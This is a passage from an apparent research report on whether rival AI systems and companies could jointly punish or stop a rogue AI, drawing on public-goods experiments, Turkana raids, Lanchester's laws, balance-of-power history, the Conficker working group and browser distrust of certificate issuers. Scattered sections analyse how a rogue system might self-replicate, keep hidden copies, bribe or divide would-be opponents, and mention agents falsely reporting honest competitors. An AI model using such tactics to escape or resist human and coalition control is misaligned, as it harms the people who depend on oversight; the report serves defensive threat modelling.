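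The effect on cooperation was large. With punishment available, players in Boston contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20, while players in Athens contributed fewer than 6. Punishment of cooperators was more common in places with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. The rules of the game were the same everywhere, so the power to punish can support cooperation in one population and do almost nothing for it in another. Anyone who lets AI agents punish each other needs to find out whether it supports cooperation among those agents. Researchers have begun to run such games with language models as players.

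#### When the target can hit back

In the experiments described so far, players could not tell who had punished them, which protected punishers from retaliation. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish them in return. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

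At Fehr and Gächter's prices, a player spends four tokens to take 12 from a free rider. If the free rider spends four tokens in retaliation, the punisher loses 16 in total. Even a modest chance of retaliation would put many people off punishing.

*Punishment*, a review of the research, suggests one reason targets retaliate. Players in these games are usually evenly matched, so a target may see the punishment as a bid for dominance and giving in as submission. The review predicts that the more people suspect a punisher of competing with them, the less they will cooperate in response to punishment. An AI system that shuts out a rival developer's system would raise the same suspicion, at least among the people who run that system.

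### Guala's objection

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that researchers had read too much into these games. He accepts that the experiments reveal something about people's motives, but denies that they explain how cooperation survives outside the laboratory, because anthropologists and historians rarely find individuals taking on serious losses to punish free riders. People in small societies gossip about an offender, mock him, avoid him or move away. When they do use violence, the group has usually agreed on it first, so no single punisher carries the whole burden or faces revenge alone.

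Castellón fits this description well. A farmer who reported a theft ran little risk and received a third of the fine, so reporting may even have been profitable. The Maghribi merchants in Greif's model also lost nothing by turning away a cheat. If Guala is right, human experience offers little support for a plan that relies on individual AI systems making sacrifices to punish others, even if many students will make such sacrifices in a laboratory when the sums are small.

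### Turkana raiding parties

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who have no chiefs with the power to enforce rules. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in pre-state warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) gathered accounts of 88 recent raids in which Turkana men tried to steal livestock from neighbouring peoples. A raiding party could include several hundred men, most of whom were neither relatives nor daily companions. Each man ran about a 1% risk of dying. He could avoid that risk by slipping away before the fighting, while the others still fought for the whole group.

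The researchers interviewed 118 men, according to the news report *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011). At least one man deserted before the fighting in 43% of the raids, and in 45% somebody behaved badly enough during the raid to deserve punishment. The community might tie an offender to a tree and beat him, or fine him. The figures count raids rather than men, so they don't show what share of men deserted. One or two deserters in a party of several hundred would be a low rate, but the true rate could be much higher.

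This is good evidence that informal punishment can be strong and common enough to matter. The sanctions were severe, no state ordered them, and they supported cooperation that was dangerous and involved hundreds of people.

The Turkana case is a less complete answer to Guala, because the Turkana do not leave punishment to brave individuals. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, explains that a coward is punished by his age mates, men born within about four to seven years of each other who herd, raid and attend gatherings together. She told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who saw another man's cowardice, and varied how the warrior responded. People disapproved of a warrior who let the coward off, and disapproved even more of one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They were also more likely to consider a punishment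 wrong if the punisher acted without consulting others or did not belong to the group responsible.

The Turkana therefore have norms about punishing as well as fighting. These norms also cover retaliation, since people disapproved more of a warrior hitting back after a deserved punishment than after an undeserved one. Punishers in Nikiforakis's experiment lacked this protection against retaliation.

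Mathew heard of no real case in which the Turkana had punished someone for failing to punish. This may be because disapproval alone is enough or because such failures are hard to spot, but her stories only measure what people say about imaginary warriors. She also suggests that people in states may punish cooperators in experiments because police and courts have allowed their informal norms about punishment to decay. Herrmann and colleagues' results do not fit this well, since they saw more punishment of cooperators where the rule of law was weaker.

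The Turkana evidence has other limits. The original study relied on men's accounts of past raids. The researchers recruited these men in one town near an ethnic border, although they sought out nomadic herders who were visiting it. Nobody compared these raids with similar raids by people who did not punish deserters. Men may also have fought for cattle, for status or out of loyalty, so the study shows that punishment and large-scale cooperation occur together, but not how much the cooperation depends on punishment.

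A Turkana raid brings together hundreds of men who may barely know each other, but the peers who know a deserter best are the ones who discipline him. The large group works because it consists of small ones that discipline their own members. The system restrains Turkana warriors only in their dealings with other Turkana. It does not protect the people whose cattle they steal, and easy punishment of deserters makes the raids more effective. A network of AI systems that disciplined its members well could likewise be dangerous to everyone outside it.

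### Which advantages depend on small scale

Some of what made punishment easy in these cases could work in much larger groups. Castellón's payment to accusers, for example, needs only a way to collect fines and check accusations. But it would also reward false reports, like those Ye and Steinhardt's agents made against honest competitors. A third of a fine of a few pennies was hardly worth lying for, but a payment large enough to interest a company might be.

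People can also agree before acting without all knowing each other. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups whose members first signal, at a small loss to themselves, whether they are willing to punish. They go ahead only if enough others signal too, and each punisher loses less as more people join in. In the game where four agents out of ten had to act together, signalling first would remove the risk of acting in vain, though each agent would still prefer to be one of the six who stay out. AI systems could exchange such signals very quickly. But the Turkana hold their discussion after the raid, when a delay does little harm, and they already accept which men should do the punishing. Companies that had never agreed on who should punish would have to settle it during an attack.

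The effort needed to watch others depends more on the setting. Watching took almost no effort in Valencia because the person most likely to suffer from a theft of water was already standing beside the canal. A firm that rents out servers is in a similar position if a customer's AI system stops paying. But the firm can't as easily see what the system does to strangers' computers, and it has less reason to look because it doesn't directly bear the loss.

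Light penalties depend even more on repeated contact. A fine of a few pennies works on a farmer who wants his neighbours' good opinion and needs the canal again in two weeks. If he ignores it, the group can impose a heavier penalty, but this works only if the group survives his first few offences and he cannot leave or come back under another name. A rogue system might meet none of these conditions.

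In all the successful cases, the offender also could not retaliate strongly. One farmer faced everybody else on his canal, and one deserter faced all his age mates. This advantage depends more on the balance of strength than on the size of the group, and a group can lose it when an offender is stronger than any one punisher.

When a single offence could ruin everyone, villagers worked to prevent it rather than rely on small fines afterwards. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes and steal water was so strong that even the guards could not be fully trusted. Ostrom reports that all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. The villagers could bear this much work because droughts are temporary.

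## Coalitions against a stronger opponent

A rogue AI system might be much stronger than any of the systems trying to stop it, unlike the water thief in Castellón or the Turkana deserter. Whether the weaker systems can make up for that with numbers depends on how many of them can act at once, and on whether the rogue system can grow stronger or divide them in the meantime.

### How small bands restrain a bully

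*Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) examines why people in communities of a few dozen to a few hundred seem to live as political equals, when the African great apes and human chiefdoms and states have marked dominance hierarchies. From a survey of many cultures, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm concluded that people keep things equal on purpose, by joining forces against any man who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate the leader. Earlier anthropologists had mostly attributed the equality to circumstances, for example that nomads cannot accumulate enough wealth for anyone to get far ahead. Boehm objected that settled farmers and herders are often egalitarian too.

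Followers can resist a dominant leader without violence. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion and removal, with assassination as the most extreme method. Disobedience and desertion leave the leader with nobody to lead.

Boehm found reports of killing from several continents. !Kung communities in southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. The Yaruro in South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. The Iliaura in Australia handed over a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to another people's vengeance party. Boehm argues that a whole community could readily get rid of such a man because he had no bodyguards or loyal police. Among the Hadza of East Africa, even one person could kill a bully by stealth at little risk.

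Killing a man was more dangerous where clans feuded, because his relatives would take revenge. But his own clan could put him to death without starting a feud. The closest equivalent for a rogue AI system would be its owner or developer shutting it down.

These reports show that coalitions of ordinary people have often beaten strong individuals, but not how often such coalitions failed, because Boehm studied societies that were still egalitarian when anthropologists described them. A society where a bully had won and founded a chiefdom would have been excluded. Groups tolerate dominant leaders more readily when they are competing with other groups, according to *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*. Developers racing each other might tolerate a dangerous system for the same reason.

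### Punishment from a distance

The biologist Paul Bingham thinks thrown weapons made this kind of coalition possible. *Human uniqueness* (Bingham, 1999) addresses why humans cooperate so widely with people who are not close relatives. *Throwing stones to kill from distance* (2018) summarises his answer, which is that humans were the first animals that could kill adults of their own species from a distance, and that everything else unusual about them, including language and morality, followed from that.

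Suppose several people want to punish a violent man. If they have only their fists, each must come within his reach, and only a few can get at him at a time. If they have stones, they can all attack together from several metres away, while he can fight back against only one or two of them. Each attacker's risk is then small, so punishing him may be worthwhile even for people who care only about themselves. *Human uniqueness-self-interest and social cooperation* (Okada and Bingham, 2008) turns this idea into a game-theoretic model. By making punishment less risky, stones reduce the second-order free-rider problem described earlier.

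As a theory of human origins, this is hard to confirm. The oldest known weapons are wooden spears about 400,000 years old, from Schöningen in Germany, and even those may have been used for stabbing rather than throwing. *The effects of extra-somatic weapons on the evolution of human cooperation* (Phillips, Li and Kendall, 2014) compared simulations with and without weapons and found that cooperative strategies did better with them. This makes the theory more plausible but doesn't show when the change happened.

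Chimpanzees also show that ganging up does not require weapons. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) describes raids in which several chimpanzees find a lone member of a neighbouring group, and one holds the victim still while the others bite and beat it. Without weapons, only three or four attackers can usually reach one victim, but that is often enough. Thrown weapons would therefore have extended the advantage of numbers to larger groups. Among the Mae Enga of New Guinea, an alert man can dodge a single arrow shot from a few dozen yards away, so the danger in battle comes from the number of arrows in the air at once.

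### Lanchester's two laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 how much difference it makes when everyone can attack at once. Suppose n equal fighters face one opponent of effectiveness q, meaning that at full strength it destroys fighters q times as fast as a single fighter could destroy it. Let m be the share of the opponent's strength that remains, starting at 1.

If every fighter can strike at once, then in a short time t the group reduces m by nt, and the opponent reduces n by qmt. The square of the group's size, n², therefore falls by about 2n × qmt, and qm² falls by about 2qm × nt. These amounts are equal, so n² − qm² stays constant.

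At the start, that difference is n² − q. If it is positive, the group cannot run out of fighters first, because running out would make the difference zero or negative. So the group wins when n² is greater than q, and the number of survivors is the square root of n² − q, a result known as Lanchester's square law. For example, ten fighters against an opponent of effectiveness 36 win with about eight left, because 100 − 36 = 64.

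If only one fighter at a time can reach the opponent, each brings a strength of 1² = 1 against it. The first reduces the opponent's strength from 36 to 35 before falling, the second reduces it to 34, and all ten leave it with 26. A group fighting one at a time wins only if n is greater than q, so it would need at least 37 fighters. This is Lanchester's linear law, under which a group's strength rises only in proportion to its size.

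Groups can also arrive in parts. The same calculation gives the following results for ten fighters against an opponent of 36.

| How the ten attack | Strength they bring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 10² = 100 | Win, about 8 left |
| Two groups of five, one after the other | 2 × 5² = 50 | Win, about 4 left |
| Five pairs, one after another | 5 × 2² = 20 | Lose |
| One at a time | 10 × 1² = 10 | Lose |

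A larger coalition is also safer for each member. In the first row, each fighter has about a 20% chance of falling. If 20 fighters attacked together, they would lose about one member, so each one's risk would be under 5%. Johnson and MacKay make the same comparison for fighters of equal skill who outnumber the other side three to one and fight to the end. Each has a one in three chance of dying under the linear law and about a one in 18 chance under the square law. The games earlier in this report gave every enforcer the same fixed loss, but under the square law, joining becomes safer as the coalition grows, so the hard part is recruiting the first few members.

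Crazy Horse's battles with the US Army illustrate both situations. In 1866 he and 2,000 Sioux surrounded and killed 81 cavalrymen. A year later he led 1,000 men against 26 soldiers and a handful of civilians behind a ring of wagons. The Sioux attacked on foot up a narrow ravine, where only the men at the front could shoot, and each of those men faced several rifles. The Sioux withdrew after several hours. The soldiers in the second battle also had new breech-loading rifles, so terrain was not the only difference.

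#### What the laws assume

The square law assumes that the opponent weakens in proportion to the damage it takes. An opponent that fights at full strength until it collapses is harder to beat, because the group then needs n² to be greater than 2q. Ten fighters would still beat an opponent with q = 36, but with about five left instead of eight.

Real battles also rarely follow the square law. Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for it in battles scant, and report that land and air battles usually come closer to the linear law. One reason is that the outnumbered side stops its enemies from ganging up, for example by fighting back to back or retreating to a narrow pass. A lone victim has no one to fight back to back with, so the square law is more believable for several attackers against one than for one army against another.

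An AI system that can copy itself will soon have copies fighting alongside it. If the opponent of effectiveness 36 runs an equally strong copy on a second machine, m becomes 2 and qm² rises from 36 to 144. The ten fighters' strength is only 100, so they lose. To win, they need more than six members for every copy. If they could fight the two copies one at a time, they would face 36 twice, or 72 in total, and would win with about five members left. But a system that keeps copying itself can replace its losses during the fight, which the laws do not account for, and one hidden copy can start again after the others have gone. The defenders can also run more copies, if their owners will pay for the computers.

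The calculation also assumes that the opponent has to defeat its enemies one by one, which may not be true if they share a weakness.

Most sanctions on an AI system also work differently from wearing down an opponent in a fight. If nine of ten server firms close its accounts, it can move to the tenth and may be no weaker than before. But if ten firms each supply a different essential service, they don't need to act together, because any one of them can stop the system by cutting it off. Lanchester's laws are most useful here as a warning that a coalition's strength depends heavily on whether its members can act at the same time.

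### Balancing and buck-passing among states

States have no government above them, and a strong one can threaten all the others. A state can balance against a stronger one by building up its own forces (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing) (Defense Priorities, 2024). The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made balancing the centre of his theory of international politics in 1979. According to Oxford University Press (2019), he based the theory on Europe and the later global system, where balancing had defeated repeated attempts at lasting domination, but he thought it held "through all centuries we can contemplate".

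Balancing can fail because each state would rather leave the work to another. Political scientists call this buck-passing, and it is the second-order free-rider problem among states. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) compares the years before the two world wars. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would fight each other to exhaustion. Stalin said in 1939 that his country would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire. Hitler was able to conquer isolated countries one after another because, as in the table above, dividing the fight into parts favoured the stronger side.

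In 1914, much the same powers had done the opposite. Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war, and Russia and France followed each other, because each thought it could not survive its ally's defeat. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging, because a member of a chain gang who falls off a cliff drags the others down too.

They explain the difference by what leaders believed about attack and defence. In 1914 most wrongly expected a quick, decisive offensive, so waiting to help an ally seemed fatal. By the late 1930s, leaders remembered the trenches and wrongly expected any attacker to get bogged down, so they thought they could safely let others fight first.

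Christensen and Snyder also reject some simpler explanations. France and the Soviet Union distrusted each other's ideology in the 1930s, but republican France had allied with the tsar before 1914. The Soviet Union had no border with Germany until September 1939, but Stalin kept passing the buck after that. These are good answers, but the theory still rests on two cases that Christensen and Snyder already knew well when they formulated it.

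If they are right, an attacker's advantage can also help a coalition form, because bystanders who expect quick and severe harm have a reason to join early. Companies that trusted their own defences too much could wait for others to act, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. Companies that expected a devastating attack might instead promise to join any response automatically, and a false report could then lead all of them to sanction an innocent system.

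Waltz thought that two superpowers would avoid both problems, because neither needs small allies to survive and neither can leave the other for someone else to confront. Consistent with this, Przepiorka and Diekmann's players found it easier to settle who should act when acting cost one victim less than the others. But if one of two dominant AI systems goes rogue, only one opponent is strong enough to face it.

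States can also join the stronger side. Schweller (1994) argues in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that they often do this to share the gains rather than out of fear. A server firm that kept a rogue system as a customer because it paid well would be doing something similar.

### The record outside modern Europe

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested balance-of-power theory in places that Waltz had not used to build it. In eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years in total, specialists examined whether states had balanced against a rising power and whether that power had come to dominate anyway. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, present the cases at greater length.

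Domination was common. Assyria came to dominate the ancient Middle East, the Mauryas most of India, Qin all of China, and Rome the whole Mediterranean. The Aztecs and the Incas built empires over their neighbours before Europeans arrived, and China was the leading power in East Asia for most of the period from 1300 to 1900. The clearest success for balancing was Greek resistance to Persia in the fifth century BCE, and even then many Greek cities stayed neutral or took Persia's side. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that their findings contradict any theory that state systems tend towards balance. Because the eight cases were chosen and two are about Rome, they cannot give a reliable rate of domination, but they are enough to refute a claim about all centuries.

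States in these systems often tried to balance against a stronger state, but some left the work to others and some recognised the threat too late. Wohlforth and colleagues also emphasise how well a conqueror could govern the territory it took. A conqueror that can raise taxes and soldiers from a new province grows stronger with each victory, while one that has to garrison it may grow weaker. They also found domination more likely when no new powers could enter the system from outside.

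The first of these conditions is worrying for AI. Rome needed years to turn a conquered province into a source of strength, but a rogue system could start running copies on a captured server almost immediately. The second is more encouraging because developers keep releasing new models, some of which would oppose a rogue system.

The rise of Qin, a state in ancient China, shows how a strong power can break up a coalition. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui criticises theorists for treating Europe as normal and ancient China as an exception, and for overlooking the strategies that help a state dominate. The other Chinese states formed alliances against Qin several times. Qin bribed their officials, made separate deals and attacked its neighbours while staying on good terms with more distant states. By 221 BCE it had conquered them all. A rogue AI system with money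 or stolen secrets could make similar offers to the companies that might act against it.

Balance-of-power theorists can reply that Waltz did not claim every balance would last. He expected states to restore a balance after something had upset it. Assyria fits this version fairly well, since the Babylonians and the Medes joined forces and destroyed it in the late seventh century BCE. Rome fits only if the theory allows several centuries for the balance to return. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the stronger versions of the theory could not be reconciled with the evidence. A weak version might be, but only if it separates the pressure on states to balance from any prediction that a balance will result. Relying on other AI systems to stop a rogue one requires that prediction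 to hold.

Stephen Walt offers a different defence, having long argued that states balance against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. This would explain why few states tried to balance against the United States after the Cold War. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) says that nobody should be surprised by other countries' current reactions to Donald Trump's threats. If he is right, no coalition would form against a seemingly harmless AI system, however powerful, until it did something that others recognised as a threat.

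## Internet companies against a worm and against untrustworthy certificate issuers

The companies that keep the internet running compete with each other, work under different laws and can rarely give each other orders. In 2009, dozens of them worked together against Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that had infected millions of Windows machines. Between 2011 and 2024, a few browser makers forced three companies out of the business of issuing certificates that vouch for websites. The browser makers achieved much more with much less effort, mainly because those companies needed other people's acceptance and Conficker did not.

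### How Conficker received its orders

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited, but many computer owners had not installed the fix. At one monitoring station, break-in attempts rose overnight from about 3,000 to 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the report, which draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm.

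A computer infected with Conficker mostly waited for instructions. Each day it computed a new list of 250 domain names (website addresses) and tried them all. The worm's author could compute the same list in advance, register one of the names and leave instructions there. Because the addresses kept changing, defenders couldn't cut off every infected machine by shutting down a few of them. The machines accepted only updates that carried the author's digital signature, so nobody else could take them over by registering a name first.

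The worm's author therefore needed only one of the names, while the defenders had to block all 250 every day. But researchers who took the program apart could compute the lists too, which let them block the names before the author could use them.

### How rival companies blocked the names

By January 2009 there were two versions of the worm, and a small company called Support Intelligence was registering about 500 of their domain names a day at its own expense (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). This was a nearly pure case of the second-order free-rider problem, since one company was paying for work that benefited everyone online. Microsoft and a few others contributed, but the arrangement could not last. A similar effort against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam, had collapsed after about two weeks for lack of money.

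The defenders then turned to the registries, which keep the master list of names under each ending, such as .com, and can block a name without buying it. Only three companies ran the five endings that the first version used. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the naming system, agreed to waive its usual fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The Chinese registry also joined. In February, Microsoft announced the coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

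Many members worked unpaid on nights and weekends. They also had private reasons to take part, such as publicity, professional contacts, data about infected computers and a fear of being left out. The group made decisions by consensus because, as one member put it, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". It stored its data at a university, Georgia Tech, to reduce suspicion between competitors.

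Blocking domain names could also hurt innocent people, because the worm's lists sometimes included real websites. One name the worm was due to contact on 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it before millions of infected machines could flood it. The group checked such names individually but still shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake. The Rendon Group found that the owners got them back quickly.

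### When the list grew to 50,000 names

The worm's author was evidently watching the defenders. In late February 2009 researchers found a new version, usually called Conficker C, that would start generating 50,000 domain names a day on 1 April. The names used about 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The defenders sent internet service providers "go packs" of information, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), while ICANN's staff contacted the registries.

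ICANN could only ask country registries to block the names, since they generally had no formal relationship with it, SecurityWeek explains. Some would not block names without a court order, and even a one-day delay mattered because the list changed daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Most registries cooperated anyway, and on 1 April the group blocked every name on the list, The Rendon Group reports.

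The longer list did not help the author in proportion to its length. Suppose the defenders miss one name in 5,000 and the author registers every name they miss. With 250 names a day, they miss one about every 20 days. Every infected machine tries that name, so the author reaches all of them that day, or an average of 5% a day. With 50,000 names, the defenders miss ten a day. But each machine tries only 500 of the 50,000, chosen at random, so each missed name lets the author reach 1% of the machines, and all ten together just under 10%.

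The defenders' work therefore grows 200-fold, while the average reach of the worm's author only doubles. But the author no longer has to wait weeks for a gap in the defenses. Conficker C also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other, so an update that reached a few of them could spread to the rest.

A week after 1 April, the author used these direct connections, not the domain names, to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on machines running Conficker C. Close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for the fake software, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Some members of the group had already suspected that the enormous list of names was a decoy to use up their time.

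### What the working group achieved

The group's main success was keeping the author from regaining control of most of the machines infected with the two earlier versions. Its known failures came in March 2009, when human error left two or three domain names unblocked and machines upgraded to Conficker C. In all, nearly a million machines upgraded. Several members thought a determined author would have found more mistakes to exploit. The author may have lost interest or been scared off by the publicity, so the absence of a major attack is only moderate evidence that blocking worked.

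The group considered not cleaning the infected computers its biggest failure, although some members told The Rendon Group that cleaning all of them may never have been realistic. At least five million still had the earlier versions of the worm at the time of the report. One member pointed out that an internet provider might pay to have its own customers' machines cleaned, but nobody pays to clean up the internet as a whole. Asghari and colleagues suggest that blocking also made cleaning less urgent, because some providers saw the neutralised worm as too small a threat to bother with. Six years on, they still counted nearly a million infected machines. National centres for helping people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and the infections seemed to be disappearing more slowly than people were replacing old Windows XP computers.

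The effort was also hard to sustain. Registries kept asking when they could stop, and some country registries eventually withdrew. Interviewees disagreed about whether they could have handled two such worms at once. One thought they could not have, because a worse program called Zeus had spread while everyone was busy with Conficker.

The working group was not purely decentralized. The Rendon Group says it succeeded mainly because ICANN and the country registries cooperated. ICANN could waive its own contract terms and knew whom to call in each country, but it could not force country registries to comply. Piscitello, who worked at ICANN, concluded that volunteers needed some formal structure to support them and that blocking lists of domain names would not scale. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can coordinate quickly when a trusted body connects them, but much weaker evidence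 that they can do so without one.

### Welchia, the worm that hunted a worm

In 2003, somebody tried cleaning infected computers without asking their owners. On 11 August that year, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Dacey (2003) told the US Congress in *Information Security* that Blaster had reportedly infected more than 120,000 computers in 36 hours. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released Welchia, also called Nachi, which entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and then searched for other computers to enter.

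Welchia created so much traffic that it overwhelmed the networks it was supposed to protect. A Navy official called it an "unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). It caused the first serious shutdown of the US Navy and Marine Corps network. The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped well with Blaster, but Welchia hit it hard because many of its computers still lacked the fix.

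Welchia also shut down some cash machines and disrupted Air Canada's check-in system, as the journalist Abreu reported. In September the State Department closed its network for nine hours after finding the worm, which stopped embassies from running background checks on visa applicants, according to Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003). Outsiders could not immediately tell which program was responsible. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported only that staff had detected Welchia at one facility.

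Welchia's author programmed the worm to delete itself in 2004. Van Dussen (2004), a network operator, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had by then cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines.

Whoever wrote Welchia did not need anyone's agreement, so they could release it without delay. But nobody else could test the program, limit its traffic or warn hospitals and airlines. Network managers also had to fight two worms, and could not assume that Welchia was meant to help. AI built to hunt rogue AI could cause the same confusion if its owner released it without telling anyone.

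But Rodney Joffe, who led the Conficker group, argued in 2009 that laws against running programs on other people's computers without permission had stopped defenders from releasing countermeasures, which he compared to vaccines. He may be right that those laws should allow some exceptions, though the Welchia case suggests that an exception should at least require testing and advance notice.

### Why websites need certificate issuers

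When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. The site presents a certificate, a file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name and then signs the certificate. The browser accepts the certificate only if the signature traces back to an issuer that the maker of the browser or operating system has approved.

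Browser makers are therefore gatekeepers. If they remove an issuer from the list, visitors to its customers' sites see a full-page warning instead of the site. The issuer can still sign certificates, but hardly anyone will buy them.

Removal does not have to be universal, either. In Greif's model of the Maghribi traders, an incomplete boycott could still deter a thief, and it works even better against certificate issuers. A shop will not buy a certificate that browsers reject for a fifth of its visitors when other issuers sell certificates that work for everyone, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, gives them away.

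The system needs strong sanctions because each issuer can do great harm. Any approved issuer can generally sign a certificate for any website, so a site's security can depend on the most careless approved issuer, even if the site has never dealt with it.

### How public logs expose a bad certificate

For years, an issuer could sign a false certificate and nobody else would know unless they happened to come across it. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to fix this and published it as an experimental specification in 2013. Chrome has required it for all new publicly trusted certificates since April 2018.

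Before selling a certificate, an issuer submits it to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within a day, and the issuer attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome rejects certificates without them. Anybody can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never ordered.

People also need to know that a log's operator has not quietly removed an entry. The log converts each certificate into a short fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing with the results until one fingerprint remains. Changing or removing any certificate would change the final fingerprint, so watchers who save and compare it can catch a dishonest operator. Proving that a certificate is in the log takes only one fingerprint per round of pairing, or about 30 for a log with a billion certificates, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

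The logs also make it easy to identify who issued a false certificate. The certificate carries its issuer's signature, which nobody else can forge without stealing the issuer's key. An accuser can publish the certificate as proof, so inventing an offence would be much harder for a competitor than it was for the Maghribi traders' rivals. The Conficker investigators, by contrast, never publicly identified the worm's author.

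But public logs only expose bad certificates if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer, Fina, signed 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a popular public service, without Cloudflare's authorisation. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring missed them, and outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Among the main browser and operating-system makers, only Microsoft had Fina on its list of trusted issuers.

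### Three withdrawals of trust

#### DigiNotar, 2011

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created at least 531 false certificates. One of them covered google.com and its subdomains. Somebody then used it to intercept what people in Iran thought were private connections to Google. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found evidence that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the certificate.

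DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. The attack became public in late August only because Chrome had a built-in list of issuers allowed to vouch for Google's own sites. An Iranian user saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a Google forum. Within days, Google, Mozilla (which makes Firefox) and Microsoft began to withdraw trust from DigiNotar.

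The Dutch government also used DigiNotar, and browser makers at first kept trusting the government's certificates. They dropped that exception after the government lost confidence in the company. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, about three weeks after the public learned of the attack. The sanction ruined the company quickly, but it came seven weeks after the intruder had created the Google certificate. It also punished the careless issuer rather than the intruder, who lost only the use of DigiNotar's certificates.

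#### Symantec, 2017–2018

Symantec was a much larger target. By Google's count, it had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in early 2015. That September, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never ordered. Symantec said its staff had been running tests, then discovered more than 2,500 other improper test certificates, most for domain names nobody had registered. Google told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 on.

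In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise outside partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 certificates were faulty and that nobody had been harmed.

The dispute was partly about what counted as the offence. Google was punishing Symantec for poor supervision rather than proven attacks, since browsers rely on issuers to catch mistakes before criminals exploit them. After months of public argument, Google set a schedule that gave websites time to change issuers. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Symantec had meanwhile sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert for $950 million and a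 stake of about 30% in DigiCert.

Even with that much notice, Mozilla postponed its own final step from October to December 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates. Users who encounter a broken site may blame the browser and switch to another. The browser maker that acts first therefore takes the largest risk, and the risk grows with the size of the issuer.

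#### Entrust, 2024

By 2024, Entrust had issued more than 26,000 certificates without a required link to its policies. Industry rules gave issuers five days to cancel such certificates, but Entrust left many in use for longer to avoid disrupting its customers. It had not suffered a known break-in or helped anyone intercept traffic, but in June 2024 Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve.

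Entrust's penalty was milder than DigiNotar's. Chrome continued to accept Entrust's existing certificates but rejected those issued after 11 November 2024. Apple's cut-off was 15 November and Mozilla's was 30 November. Entrust began reselling another issuer's certificates and in 2025 sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor.

The browser makers' response varied with the danger, as penalties did in Ostrom's villages. They took days to act when attackers were already using false certificates, and over a year when a huge issuer had been careless. When the faults were mostly administrative, they stopped trusting only the issuer's new certificates. An issuer can also expect smaller demands before browsers stop trusting it, such as Google's demand that Symantec log every certificate it issued.

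### Whether the browser makers are a central authority

This arrangement may not be very decentralized. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla control nearly all the important lists of trusted issuers, and Chrome alone accounts for about two-thirds of web browsing. An issuer that Google rejects loses its business whatever the others decide. To an issuer, Google looks much like a regulator that sets the rules, decides whether they were broken and enforces the penalty.

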